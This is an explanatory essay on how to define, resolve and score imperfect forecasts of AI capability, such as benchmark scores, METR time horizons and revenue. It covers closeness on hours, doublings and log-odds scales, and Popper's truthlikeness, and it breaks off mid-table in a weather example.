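# Ranking rival forecasts of AI progress when all of them are partly wrong

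## What is being ranked and what counts as wrong

Forecasts of AI capability are statements about how capable AI systems will be at a later time. Research institutes, AI companies, expert panels and individual writers publish them. Some cover the next few months and others extend to the end of the century. Hardly any are exactly right. A test score might be 81% when the forecast was 88%, or a milestone might arrive in a different year from the one forecast. Anyone deciding which forecaster to listen to next time therefore has to rank wrong forecasts, which requires some agreement on what each forecast was about.

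### The quantities

The simplest thing to forecast is a model's score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a marking scheme. SWE-bench Verified, for example, has 500 real software problems in Python, and a model's score is the share it solves. Such scores have a ceiling, which forecasters sometimes overlook. In a survey by the website AI Digest, 421 people predicted where AI would stand at the end of 2025. One of the benchmarks was RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning problems on which the starting code scores 0 and a human expert scores 1. Epoch AI, a research institute that analysed the answers, calculated that the average score could not exceed about 1.82, but some respondents had predicted higher scores.

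A time horizon has no ceiling. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. The evaluation group METR introduced the measure, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. An AI agent then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve on which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer:

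$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *t* is the time a task takes a human, *h* is the 50% horizon (*p* is one half when *t* = *h*), and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the *t* at which *p* equals 0.8, which is a quarter of the 50% horizon when β = 1.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people; agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent with that horizon can't necessarily do whatever an experienced employee does in two hours, because METR's professionals come to each task without background and the tasks are mostly tidy, self-contained software work. Agents do worse on messier work. METR put the 80% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at a little over three hours in May 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents inside the company completed 46% of real research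 tasks of two to four hours in October 2026.

Effective compute is training computation multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. For example, ten times the computation with algorithms three times as efficient gives thirty times the effective compute. Nobody can measure it directly, because calling an algorithm "three times as efficient" requires some way to tell when two models are equally capable. Forecasters therefore often use a composite such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

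The speedup of AI research is the hardest of these quantities to define, because people use the phrase for different things. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked at how fast the company's models were improving. Their scores on a capabilities index had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to figures quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Staff who used the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI. A forecast of "a threefold speedup" would therefore be too high if judged by the models' rate of improvement and far too low if judged by staff's impressions of their own output.

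Revenue is easier to count, though it also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company sells rather than keeps for research. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts the leading companies' revenue growth, excluding Google's Gemini, at 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and an annualised 8 times in early 2026.

Several of these quantities grow by multiplication, which is why forecasters talk about doubling times. A horizon of one hour that doubles every six months reaches two hours after six months, four after a year, eight after eighteen months and sixteen after two years. On an ordinary chart, these five numbers form a curve that gets steeper. On a logarithmic scale, where every doubling takes up the same height, they lie on a straight line whose slope is determined by the doubling time.

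The scale also changes how bad an error looks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the best-known scenario overstates the length of real research tasks AI can handle by a factor of more than 100, but grants that a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings. At the rate METR (2026) gives for 2019 to 2025, one doubling roughly every seven months, progress would close a hundredfold gap in just under four years.

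### The forms

Many forecasts predict a value for a set date. The median forecast in the AI Digest survey was that the best SWE-bench Verified score at the end of 2025 would be 88%, but the actual score was 80.9%. Other forecasts predict when AI will reach a set level. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median forecast for when an AI would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters (people selected for top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments), and 2037 among the general public.

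A third form gives only a growth rate, such as "horizons double every seven months". Forecasts of the other kinds often imply a growth rate too. The same panel, surveyed from late April 2026, also forecast the longest 80% horizon at the end of the year. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours, compared with an actual longest horizon of 1.5 hours when the survey opened. That implies 1.2 doublings in a little over eight months, or one every seven months, which almost exactly matches the long-run trend, whether or not any expert calculated it that way. Before the survey closed, Mythos Preview had already reached a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes.

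A written scenario is a forecast in the form of a story with dates. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, is the best known, and it makes many claims on topics ranging from benchmark scores to Chinese industrial policy.

Lastly there are models with parameters, where the forecaster supplies inputs and arithmetic supplies the date. A small one comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Its target is the Automated Coder, an AI so good that the leading company would sooner dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model tracks coding uplift *U*, the factor by which AI speeds up those engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the quantity that doubles is *U* − 1. If it doubles every *d* months, the waiting time is

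$$T = d \cdot \log_2 \frac{U_{target} - 1}{U_{now} - 1}$$

In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, put the present uplift at 2, the target at 20 and the doubling time at 5 months. Reaching the target then takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings, which is 21 months and gives a date of May 2028. Raising the target to 32 delays the date by less than four months. Shortening the doubling time to 3.5 months, as one reading of Anthropic's staff surveys suggests, brings it forward by more than six. Two people can therefore agree on nearly everything in such a model and still publish dates far apart. One person's dates can also change quickly. Kokotajlo's median for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid 2028 in about three months, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

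### Stated uncertainty

The examples so far are point forecasts, which name one value or date. A distribution forecast spreads probability over the possibilities. Its median is the value with half the probability on either side, and a credible interval is a range to which the forecaster gives a stated probability. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts forecast the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means an AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work at a tolerable cost. Their median was 2050, and they gave a 25% chance that AGI arrives by 2039 and a 75% chance that it arrives by 2065, so 2039 to 2065 is a 50% credible interval.

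Those dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. Treated as one person's forecast, the answers imply a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and a 60% chance by 2065, so the chance passes 50% somewhere between those years. Anyone who records the forecast as "experts say 2050" will be grading a claim the experts did not make. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) attach a different condition. They expect an AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

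Resolving a forecast means deciding, under rules set beforehand, what the outcome was. That decision can be less reliable than the forecast. Epoch AI first recorded the year-end score on OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the error of the median forecast of 60%. OpenAI dropped "persuasion" from its list of tracked risks during the year, so a question about that rating never resolved. Forecasts of time horizons are hard to resolve because the measurements are imprecise. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Forecasts of 6 hours and 60 hours would both fit within that interval.

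Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies, so events given 80% should happen about 80% of the time. It has to be judged over many forecasts, because the outcome of a single question is almost no evidence about it. The median respondent to AI Digest gave 60% to a rise in OpenAI's cybersecurity risk rating, 65% to a rise for model autonomy, and 30% to a rise for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose. Events given 30% should happen about three times in ten, so the third rise doesn't show that the 30% was a mistake. The three questions were surely not independent, since one company set every rating, but if they had been, a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave these probabilities would see all three ratings rise about 12% of the time.

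### Why "wrong" settles so little

An exact forecast of a continuous quantity is almost certain to be wrong, so all the rival forecasts will be wrong, but some will be closer than others. The survey's median forecast for RE-Bench was 1.1, and the outcome was 1.13. For Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, the median forecast was 62%, and the outcome was 82%.

The direction of a forecast's error can matter as much as its size, since someone preparing for dangerous systems loses more from a forecast that is too slow than from one that is too fast. Zvi recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. That was an underestimate, though its upper end matches the low end of the 1.3 to 3 times overall speedup that METR would not find surprising at Anthropic.

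A forecast can miss because it started from old data as well as because it misjudged growth. Respondents to the AI Digest survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025. The actual figure was $30.4 billion, 1.9 times as much. The survey had given respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on old data for OpenAI. Epoch AI puts the true total at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. If respondents based their forecasts on the survey's figure, they expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold, and it grew about 4.8-fold. On that assumption, the outdated starting figure accounts for a factor of 1.36 and the misjudged growth for a factor of 1.4, so nearly half of the miss, measured in doublings, came from the questionnaire.

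*Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) uses invented forecasters to separate two further causes of error. Some know less than the best forecaster but make ideal use of what they know, so more information would help them. Two others know as much as the best forecaster but draw the wrong probabilities from it, one too pessimistic and one too optimistic. Their forecasts are misspecified, meaning they do not match the process that produces the outcome.

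Stated confidence also affects how wrong a forecast is. Two forecasters who both predicted 88% for SWE-bench Verified made the same point forecast, but the one who was nearly sure the score would land between 86% and 90% made a worse mistake than the one who allowed for anything from 70% to 95%.

### Three standards

In meteorology, Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished a forecast's consistency with the forecaster's real judgement, its quality (how well it matches what happened) and its value to people making decisions. For AI forecasts, it helps to split quality into parts and to add something Murphy's list omits.

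Predictive success is a forecast's score on outcomes, under some formula for grading probabilities. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) warns that the choice of formula determines which of two imperfect forecasts ranks higher. Closeness is the distance between the predicted outcome and the actual one, and is related to what philosophers call truthlikeness. Soundness is whether the starting figures, growth rates and assumptions behind the forecast were right, regardless of the answer they produced. Weather services can perhaps ignore soundness because they get a new outcome every day. A long-range model such as Bio Anchors, a 2020 attempt to date transformative AI from estimates of the computation it would need, may have no outcome to score for decades, but people can check its parts in the meantime.

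Two invented forecasts show how the standards can produce different rankings. On 1 January the best AI has a time horizon of 2 hours. The horizon doubles every four months, reaching 16 hours by the end of the year. Petra had the doubling time right but started from an outdated figure of 1 hour, and forecast 8 hours, with an 80% interval from about 3 to 20. Colin started from 4 hours, twice the true figure, and assumed a doubling every eight months, half the true pace. These errors partly cancelled, and Colin forecast 11 hours, with an 80% interval from 10 to 13.

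Colin wins on closeness, with a forecast that was off by half a doubling, while Petra's was off by a whole one. The winner on predictive success depends on the formula. Petra had put about 9% on the range from 14 to 18 hours and Colin about 1%, so Petra wins by a wide margin on the logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability given to what happened. Colin can still win under a rule that also counts probability placed near the outcome. Petra wins on soundness, with one bad input to Colin's two. If Colin had been as uncertain as Petra, with an interval from about 4.5 to 28 hours, Colin would have put more probability than Petra around 16 hours and won on the logarithmic score as well as on closeness, without reasoning any better.

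The difference shows up in their forecasts for the following year. Both start again from the correct 16 hours and keep their growth rates, so Petra forecasts 128 hours and Colin 45. Petra is exactly right if the horizon keeps doubling every four months, and Colin is if growth slows to a doubling every eight months. In the second case, Petra's growth rate, which had looked sound, was right only for one fast year.

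## Fixing the claims, dates and outcomes before grading

Before anyone can score a forecast, somebody has to write down what it predicted, by what date and under what conditions, what the forecaster could have known, and who decides the outcome. In the AI Digest survey for 2025, the organisers did more of this work in advance than most forecasters do. They published definitions, starting scores and rules about which AI systems counted, but most of the eleven questions still had problems with these steps.

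### The exact quantity

"The best score on SWE-bench Verified" is ambiguous because a score depends on how many attempts the AI gets at each problem. In December 2024 OpenAI reported 71.7% for its new model o3. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, didn't count this score because it was the best of five attempts at each problem, and a working programmer can't see the hidden tests that reveal which attempt succeeded. On RE-Bench, they accepted a score for which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had made 128 attempts at each task, because all 128 together cost less than the human work they were compared with. Both decisions are reasonable, but a forecaster who assumed a different rule was predicting a different number from the one being graded.

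Incomplete tests are usually a smaller problem. Anthropic ran only 39 of Cybench's 40 tasks and its model solved 32, as the researcher Ajeya Cotra points out on the blog Planned Obsolescence. The official score is therefore 82%, and including the missing task would have made it either 80% or 82.5%. Missing tasks matter more for RE-Bench. The question covered seven tasks, but the outcome of 1.13 comes from Gemini 3 Pro's results on five. The estimated ceilings of the seven range from 1.25 to 2.53, so the average depends on which two are missing. The outcome is also only the best published score, and Epoch AI says Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if anyone had run them.

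Measured progress also depends on who runs the test. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the organisers estimated o3's score at 24%, based on OpenAI's results and adjusted to fit a rule that the AI may not cost more than a human doing the same work. Epoch AI's best figure for o3 was about 18.7%, and its tests also supplied the final outcome, 40.7%. The year's progress was therefore about 17 points from the organisers' starting figure, or 22 points from Epoch AI's. A forecaster who reached 40.7% by adding 17 points to 24% predicted the final score correctly but underestimated the growth by about 5 points on Epoch AI's measurements.

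Traders argued over the same thing in Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, a prediction market tied to the survey. An earlier market had paid out on "above 30%" because OpenAI reported 32% for its model o3-mini, using its own tools and extra computing time. One trader objected that this was more than double Epoch AI's score. Another replied that the rules covered AI systems, including their tools, rather than bare models.

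The revenue question was about annualised revenue, which is one month's revenue times twelve. Cotra first read it as revenue for the whole of 2025, and that total was close to Cotra's forecast of $17 billion. Cotra rejected that reading after recalling that the forecast was the survey's starting figure multiplied by an expected growth rate, so annualised revenue was the fair comparison. Epoch AI read 33 written explanations for this question and found nine that clearly referred to annualised revenue, two that referred to full-year revenue and 22 that didn't indicate either. xAI also bought the social network X during the year, so the organisers had to estimate how much of xAI's revenue came from AI.

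### What each forecaster could know

The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and OpenAI announced o3 partway through. The announcement raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%, already above earlier respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025. Epoch AI puts the early group's median about 30 points below the outcome and the later group's about 10 points above it. The median of all respondents was 40%, less than a point from the outcome, but that figure depended on how many people answered before the announcement, and neither group was nearly as accurate by itself.

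Ranks also change when forecasters are compared only with people who had the same news. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* lists Daniel Kokotajlo as 41st of 413 forecasters overall but 8th of the 138 who answered before o3. His colleague Jonas Vollmer came 10th overall and 8th of the 275 who answered afterwards. Vollmer is ahead either way, but the gap shrinks from top 2% against top 10% overall to top 3% against top 6% within their groups. The early forecasters are still partly at fault, since they could have allowed for a surprise by giving a wide range.

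A forecast's date sets a limit on what the forecaster could have known, but the forecaster may have relied on older information. The organisers took several weeks to update the reference scores in the questionnaire, so some respondents were still reasoning from 55% on SWE-bench Verified when better results existed. On Cybench, the organisers told everyone that the best score was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. The median forecast of 62% implied a rise of 27 points. Adding that rise to the correct starting score gives 72%, which cuts the error from 20 points to 10. The revenue question also used an outdated figure for OpenAI, from August 2024.

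Whether to correct for an error in a forecast's starting figure depends on the purpose of the ranking. A grader who wants to find people with good judgement about growth should compare predicted growth with actual growth. A grader who wants to know whose published numbers to trust should leave the error in, because checking the starting figure is part of a forecaster's job.

### When the yardstick changes

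OSWorld changed while the forecasts were pending. In July 2025 XLANG, the research group that made it, released a revised version, OSWorld-Verified, after about ten people spent two months fixing more than 300 reported problems. Most of the task instructions and grading code changed, according to Epoch AI, and a further 10% of the instructions have changed since.

Scores on the two versions don't convert neatly. In the discussion of Manifold's *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?*, a trader compared systems that had results on both. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 26–28% to about 36%, while the score of OpenAI's computer-using agent fell from 36% to about 31%. Eli Lifland, who decided the survey's outcomes, wrote in the same discussion that the original version should count. But OSWorld's makers had stopped reporting scores on it, so Lifland expected to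 have to ask them for one, estimate it or void the question.

Epoch AI's later correction of the outcome from 66.3% to 72.6% was large enough to reorder forecasters. When forecasts are ranked by distance from the outcome, the lower of two forecasts wins if the outcome falls below their midpoint. The correction therefore reversed the ranking of every pair with a midpoint between 66.3% and 72.6%. For example, forecasts of 60% and 78% have a midpoint of 69%, so the 60% forecast wins under the original figure but loses under the corrected one.

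FrontierMath changed after the survey ended. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) describes a June 2026 update that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. Scores rose and the order of the models stayed much the same, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Grades for 2025 should not change, since the forecasts and the outcome both referred to the old version. But the update does affect how to grade forecasts that were still open. In January 2026, for example, Cotra expected a score of about 80% on the three easier tiers by the end of the year. That forecast referred to the uncorrected problems, so grading it on the corrected ones would make 80% easier for the models to reach.

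METR's move to Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026 is the best documented case, because METR published old and new estimates side by side. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228. It also switched to different software for running the tests, with little effect on most results. These are some of the 50% horizons before and after:

| Model | Old estimate (minutes) | New estimate (minutes) | New ÷ old |
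|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | 0.42 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 1.07 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 1.29 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 1.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 1.11 |

Older models moved down and newer ones up, so the trend got steeper. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Suppose someone had forecast in December 2025 that this trend would continue for a year, starting from Opus 4.5. On the old estimates that means

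$$289 \times 2^{365/165} \approx 1{,}340 \text{ minutes},$$

or 22 hours. On the new estimates it means 320 × 2^(365/131), or about 37 hours. The models were the same in both calculations.

A grader with a pending forecast can keep running new models on the old tasks. This is closest to what the forecaster meant, but METR's old suite had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more, too few to distinguish a 24-hour horizon from a 40-hour one. Accepting whatever METR publishes is simpler, but the forecaster then bears the risk that the task suite changes. The grader can also convert the forecast using models with estimates on both suites, as statisticians link an old price index to a new one.

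Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50% horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, made when the record was 4 hours 49 minutes on the old tasks. Cotra expected METR to need new tasks and decided not to worry about it. The newer models in the table, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet on, gained between 7% and 55% on the January tasks, so 24 hours on the old tasks might correspond to anything from 26 to 37 hours on the January ones. METR changed the tasks again in November 2026, adding much longer ones, and Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models now manage tasks of about a human work week. If that means 40 hours, the forecast was too low with or without conversion. It missed by about three-quarters of a doubling without conversion and about a tenth of a doubling at the top of the converted range. Neither estimate accounts for the differences between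 the January and November tasks.

Results can also change when the tasks stay the same. In March 2026 METR fixed a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated recent models' 50% horizons, which lowered them by up to 20%. METR (2026) then tried other reasonable curves, which lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to just over 7. A question about time horizons should therefore specify the version of the analysis as well as the tasks, or be settled by the figure on METR's website on a given day.

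### Forecasts with conditions attached

The AI Futures Project used to leave unclear whether its dates for the Automated Coder and later milestones allowed for regulation and other slowdowns. In 2026 the group admitted that its supporting notes implied they did, although some of its forecasters had assumed no slowdowns. It decided that from then on all its dates would assume progress as fast as is technically feasible.

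This makes the dates harder to grade, though not impossible. The actual arrival date is the feasible date plus a delay:

$$T_{actual} = T_{feasible} + D, \qquad D \ge 0$$

Here *D* is the delay from everything other than technical difficulty. It can't be negative, so an early arrival always counts against a forecast. If the Automated Coder arrives in March 2027, a forecast of May 2028 was too late, whatever governments did. If it arrives in May 2030, the forecaster can attribute the extra two years to *D*. Nobody can observe the world without the delay, so the grader needs a separate estimate of *D*. If laws and voluntary pauses delayed the arrival by at most six months, the forecast was still at least eighteen months too early.

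Taken literally, the condition is never true. Companies test models before release and use computing power to serve customers instead of training, and a forecaster could blame either for any late arrival. The later update by Lifland and colleagues has a better condition, that nobody deliberately slows development by much, but "much" needs a number. One workable version would void the forecast if a law or an agreement between companies delays a leading developer's next training run by more than three months.

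Forecasters can also avoid the problem by giving more probabilities. Suppose someone thinks a milestone has a 60% chance of arriving by 2029 if there is no slowdown and a 20% chance if there is one, and puts the chance of no slowdown at 70%. The overall probability is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 48%. Anyone who compares this person's 60% with another forecaster's unconditional 48% will see a disagreement where there may be none. If the forecaster records all three numbers, a grader can score the overall forecast whatever happens, along with the conditional forecast whose condition was met.

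### Who decides

OpenAI replaced its risk framework in April 2025, when four survey questions depended on it. Two had already resolved. In May, Binksmith and colleagues announced that the other two, on persuasion and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, would resolve as ambiguous. The persuasion question stayed void, so everyone's forecasts on it dropped out of the ranking. The other question had a near equivalent in the new framework, and the organisers later resolved it "yes" instead. The median respondent had given that event only 30%, so the reversal lowered most people's scores. Either decision is defensible, but it would have been better to agree on a substitute before anyone knew the answer.

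Lifland decided the outcomes and chose the scoring method, and therefore stayed anonymous on the leaderboard. Colleagues at the AI Futures Project were still listed by name. There's no sign that this affected any decision, but a judge with no colleagues in the contest would have been better.

Forecasters who grade themselves may also be tempted to improve the wording of their predictions. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that AI would probably not match a top player's win rate in the game *Slay the Spire 2* that year. When Cotra graded the prediction that August in Planned Obsolescence (2026), the wording specified a top player who had been playing for 50 hours. The new wording is clearer, and the verdict was "not yet" under either version. In a closer case, such an edit could change the verdict, so graders should work from a dated copy of the original prediction.

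### A checklist and a worked claim

- **Quantity:** Name the benchmark version, the number of attempts, the spending limit and whose measurement counts.
- **Dates:** Give one deadline for the event and another for the decision about it.
- **Information:** Record when each person answered and the best figures public at that time.
- **Condition:** Say how to tell whether it held, and what happens to the forecast if it didn't.
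- **Changes:** Choose a substitute in case the test changes or its publisher drops it.
- **Judge:** Name someone with no stake in the result, and set a date after which corrections no longer count.

Another of Cotra's January predictions shows why this is worth the effort. Cotra gave about a 20% chance that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to write from scratch a paper that "could get published" in a top mathematics or theoretical computer science venue. By August AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with machine-checked proofs, and Cotra thought the milestone had been reached. Several people replied that the agents couldn't explain their results well enough to write the paper. Cotra had mostly been thinking of the mathematics, and called the prediction ambiguous but "beaten in spirit".

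A version that someone else could grade might read:

> An AI system will write a complete mathematics paper from a prompt of at most 200 words that states a problem and gives no hint of the proof. Nobody will edit the paper except to format it. The system's operators will submit it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, *Inventiones Mathematicae* or the *Journal of the American Mathematical Society* by 31 December 2026, and publish the prompt and the full log. The journal will accept it by 31 December 2028. If all three journals refuse AI-written papers as a matter of policy, the question is void. A named mathematician who has made no forecast on this question will decide the outcome by 31 January 2029.

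The two-year gap stops slow refereeing from counting as a failure of AI. The 200-word limit is arbitrary, and the claim is narrower than the original. A forecaster who cares more about theorems than prose should make a separate claim that an AI will solve one of a list of open problems, and use a proof checker to settle it.

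## Measuring how close a wrong forecast came

Suppose the longest time horizon is 1 hour at the start of a year and 4 hours at the end. Forecaster A predicted 2 hours and forecaster B predicted 7. A missed by 2 hours and B by 3, so A was closer. But horizons grow by doubling, and in doublings the errors are

$$A: \log_2\frac{4}{2} = 1 \qquad\qquad B: \log_2\frac{7}{4} \approx 0.81$$

so B was closer. Both calculations are correct.

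### Hours, doublings and months

The two scales disagree only if the outcome falls between two averages of the forecasts. In hours, A is closer if the outcome is below the ordinary average, which is 4.5. In doublings, A is closer if the outcome is below the geometric mean, √(2 × 7), or about 3.7. An outcome of 4 hours lies between these figures, so the scales disagree. This range is narrower when the forecasts are closer together, and for forecasts of 3 and 5 hours it runs only from 3.87 to 4. If both forecasts are too low, or both too high, the scales agree, because the same forecast is nearer on any scale that keeps larger numbers larger.

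Measuring error in hours favours low forecasts. The actual horizon was 4 hours, so a forecast of zero would have missed by 4 hours and beaten a forecast of 9, which would have missed by 5. Percentage errors have the same fault, since no forecast can be more than 100% too low. Measured in doublings, a forecast of zero is infinitely far from the outcome, which seems fairer for a prediction that AI will be unable to do anything.

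Errors can also be measured in months. The horizon doubled twice in twelve months, or once every six. It reached A's 2 hours at the end of June, so A was 6 months out. At the same rate it will reach B's 7 hours 4.8 months into the next year, so B was 4.8 months out and is again closer. If the doubling time is constant, the error in months equals the error in doublings times the doubling time, so both scales always rank the forecasts the same way. But B's error in months depends on growth that hasn't happened yet. If growth slows to one doubling every eight months, the horizon will take 6.5 months to reach 7 hours, and A will have been closer in time.

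When a grader converts a real forecast's error from doublings to months, the result depends heavily on which trend supplies the doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days for the whole trend since 2019, 131 days for the trend since 2023 and 89 days for the trend since 2024. An error of one doubling is therefore 6.4, 4.3 or 2.9 months.

### Scores near a ceiling

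Benchmark scores can't double indefinitely, so they need a different scale. Suppose the best score on a benchmark ends the year at 95%, when C had predicted 90% and D 98.5%. D was closer in percentage points, with an error of 3.5 against 5. The usual alternative is log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures:

$$L(s) = \ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

The log-odds are 2.94 for the outcome, 2.20 for C's forecast and 4.18 for D's. C's error is 0.75 and D's is 1.24. C was closer because it missed the number of failures by a smaller factor. The AI failed 5 tasks in every 100, while C expected 10 failures, twice as many, and D expected 1.5, less than a third as many.

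Using log-odds also changes how the errors in the AI Digest survey for 2025 compare. The median forecast was 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified (88% against an actual 80.9%) and almost 13 points too low on OSWorld (60% against the corrected 72.6%). In log-odds the two errors are nearly equal, at 0.55 and 0.57.

Under METR's curve, an AI's log-odds of success on a task are β ln(*h*/*t*), where *t* is the time the task takes a human and *h* is the AI's 50% horizon. Each doubling of the horizon therefore adds β ln 2 to the log-odds, whatever the starting score. If all the tasks in a benchmark were equally long and the horizon doubled steadily, log-odds would rise at a constant rate, and errors in log-odds would convert directly into months. With β = 1 and a doubling every six months, C would be off by 6.5 months and D by 10.7.

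Real benchmarks are less regular, partly because tasks of similar length are not equally hard. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Faulty tasks also lower the highest possible score. If 3% of a benchmark's tasks are impossible to pass, the real ceiling is 97%. D's forecast is then above the ceiling and has no log-odds, and C's error, measured against the lower ceiling, grows from 0.75 to 1.3.

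### Popper's definition and its refutation

Since the 1960s philosophers have discussed a more general version of this problem, called truthlikeness, which is how close a false theory or statement comes to the truth. Some cases seem easy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) gives the example of the number of planets, which is eight, so "nine" is false but much closer to the truth than "nine billion". Karl Popper, a philosopher of science, needed a general account of such judgements because he thought that science mostly replaces false theories with other false theories, and that this is progress only if the later ones are closer to the truth.

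Popper's definition compares what follows from each theory. The true statements that follow from a theory *A* are its truth content, *A<sub>T</sub>*, and the false ones are its falsity content, *A<sub>F</sub>*. *A* is closer to the truth than *B* if

$$B_T \subseteq A_T \quad \text{and} \quad A_F \subseteq B_F,$$

and at least one of the two pairs of sets differs. In words, *A* has all of *B*'s true consequences and no false ones that *B* lacks, and it does better than *B* on at least one count.

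In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that no false theory can meet this definition. *Why Popper's definition of truthlikeness fails* (Oddie and Cevolani 2022) gives the proof in two halves. Let *A* be a false theory, and let *f* be one of its false consequences.

Suppose first that *A* has a true consequence *a* that *B* lacks.

1. *A* implies both *a* and *f*, so it implies the combined statement "*a* and *f*".
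2. That statement is false, because *f* is false.
3. *B* doesn't imply it, because *B* would then imply *a*.
4. So *A* has a false consequence that *B* lacks, which the definition forbids.

Now suppose instead that *B* has a false consequence *g* that *A* avoids.

1. The statement "if *f* then *g*" is true, because in logic a conditional with a false first part counts as true.
2. *B* implies it, because *B* implies *g*.
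3. *A* doesn't imply it, because *A* implies *f* and would then imply *g* as well.
4. So *B* has a true consequence that *A* lacks, which the definition also forbids.

*A* therefore can't contain a truth that *B* lacks without also containing a falsehood that *B* lacks, or avoid one of *B*'s falsehoods without losing one of *B*'s truths. Oddie (1986) notes in *Popper on Truthlikeness* that Carl Hempel had proved a slightly narrower result in 1970 but never published it.

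For example, the best scores on SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld were both above 70% at the end of 2025. Suppose Nina had predicted that only SWE-bench would pass 70%, and Omar that neither would. Nina made one mistake and Omar two, but oddly, neither was closer by Popper's definition. Nina's forecast implies the falsehood "SWE-bench passed and OSWorld didn't", which Omar's doesn't imply. Omar's also implies a truth that Nina's doesn't, "if OSWorld didn't pass, SWE-bench didn't either", which is true only because OSWorld did pass.

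Popper responded that a precise definition wasn't necessary, which Mapping Ignorance's *Closer to the truth (2)* (2025) calls disappointing. He was also tempted to compare truth contents alone. Under that rule, adding any claim to a false theory, however silly, would bring it closer to the truth. "There are nine planets, all made of green cheese" would count as closer than "there are nine planets". Similarly, adding random predictions to a written scenario with one mistake in it would count as an improvement.

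Tichý and Risto Hilpinen proposed starting from similarity to the truth instead. Suppose weather is either hot or cold, rainy or dry, and windy or still, and the actual weather is hot, rainy and windy. A forecast of "cold, rainy and windy" then has one error, and "cold, dry and still" has three. If a forecast leaves something open, one option is to average the errors over all the possibilities it allows. A forecast that allows any weather averages 1.5 errors, while "hot, rainy and still" has one, so an informative but wrong forecast can be closer to the truth than one that rules nothing out.

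Other ways to combine the errors give other rankings. By average error, "cold and dry" (2.5) is closer than "cold, dry and still" (3). Ilkka Niiniluoto's measure averages the smallest error among the possibilities with the sum of all their errors, which favors definite forecasts. "Cold and dry" then scores 3.5 and "cold, dry and still" scores 3, so the forecast with the extra mistake ranks as closer.

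Miller objected that the number of errors in a forecast depends on the vocabulary used to state it. In his example, weather is "minnesotan" if it is hot and rainy or cold and dry, and "arizonan" if it is hot and windy or cold and still. Together with "hot", these two words can describe every kind of weather that "hot", "rainy" and "windy" can.

| | Original words | Errors | New words | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
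| Actual weather | hot, rainy, windy | 0 | hot, minnesotan, arizonan | 0 |
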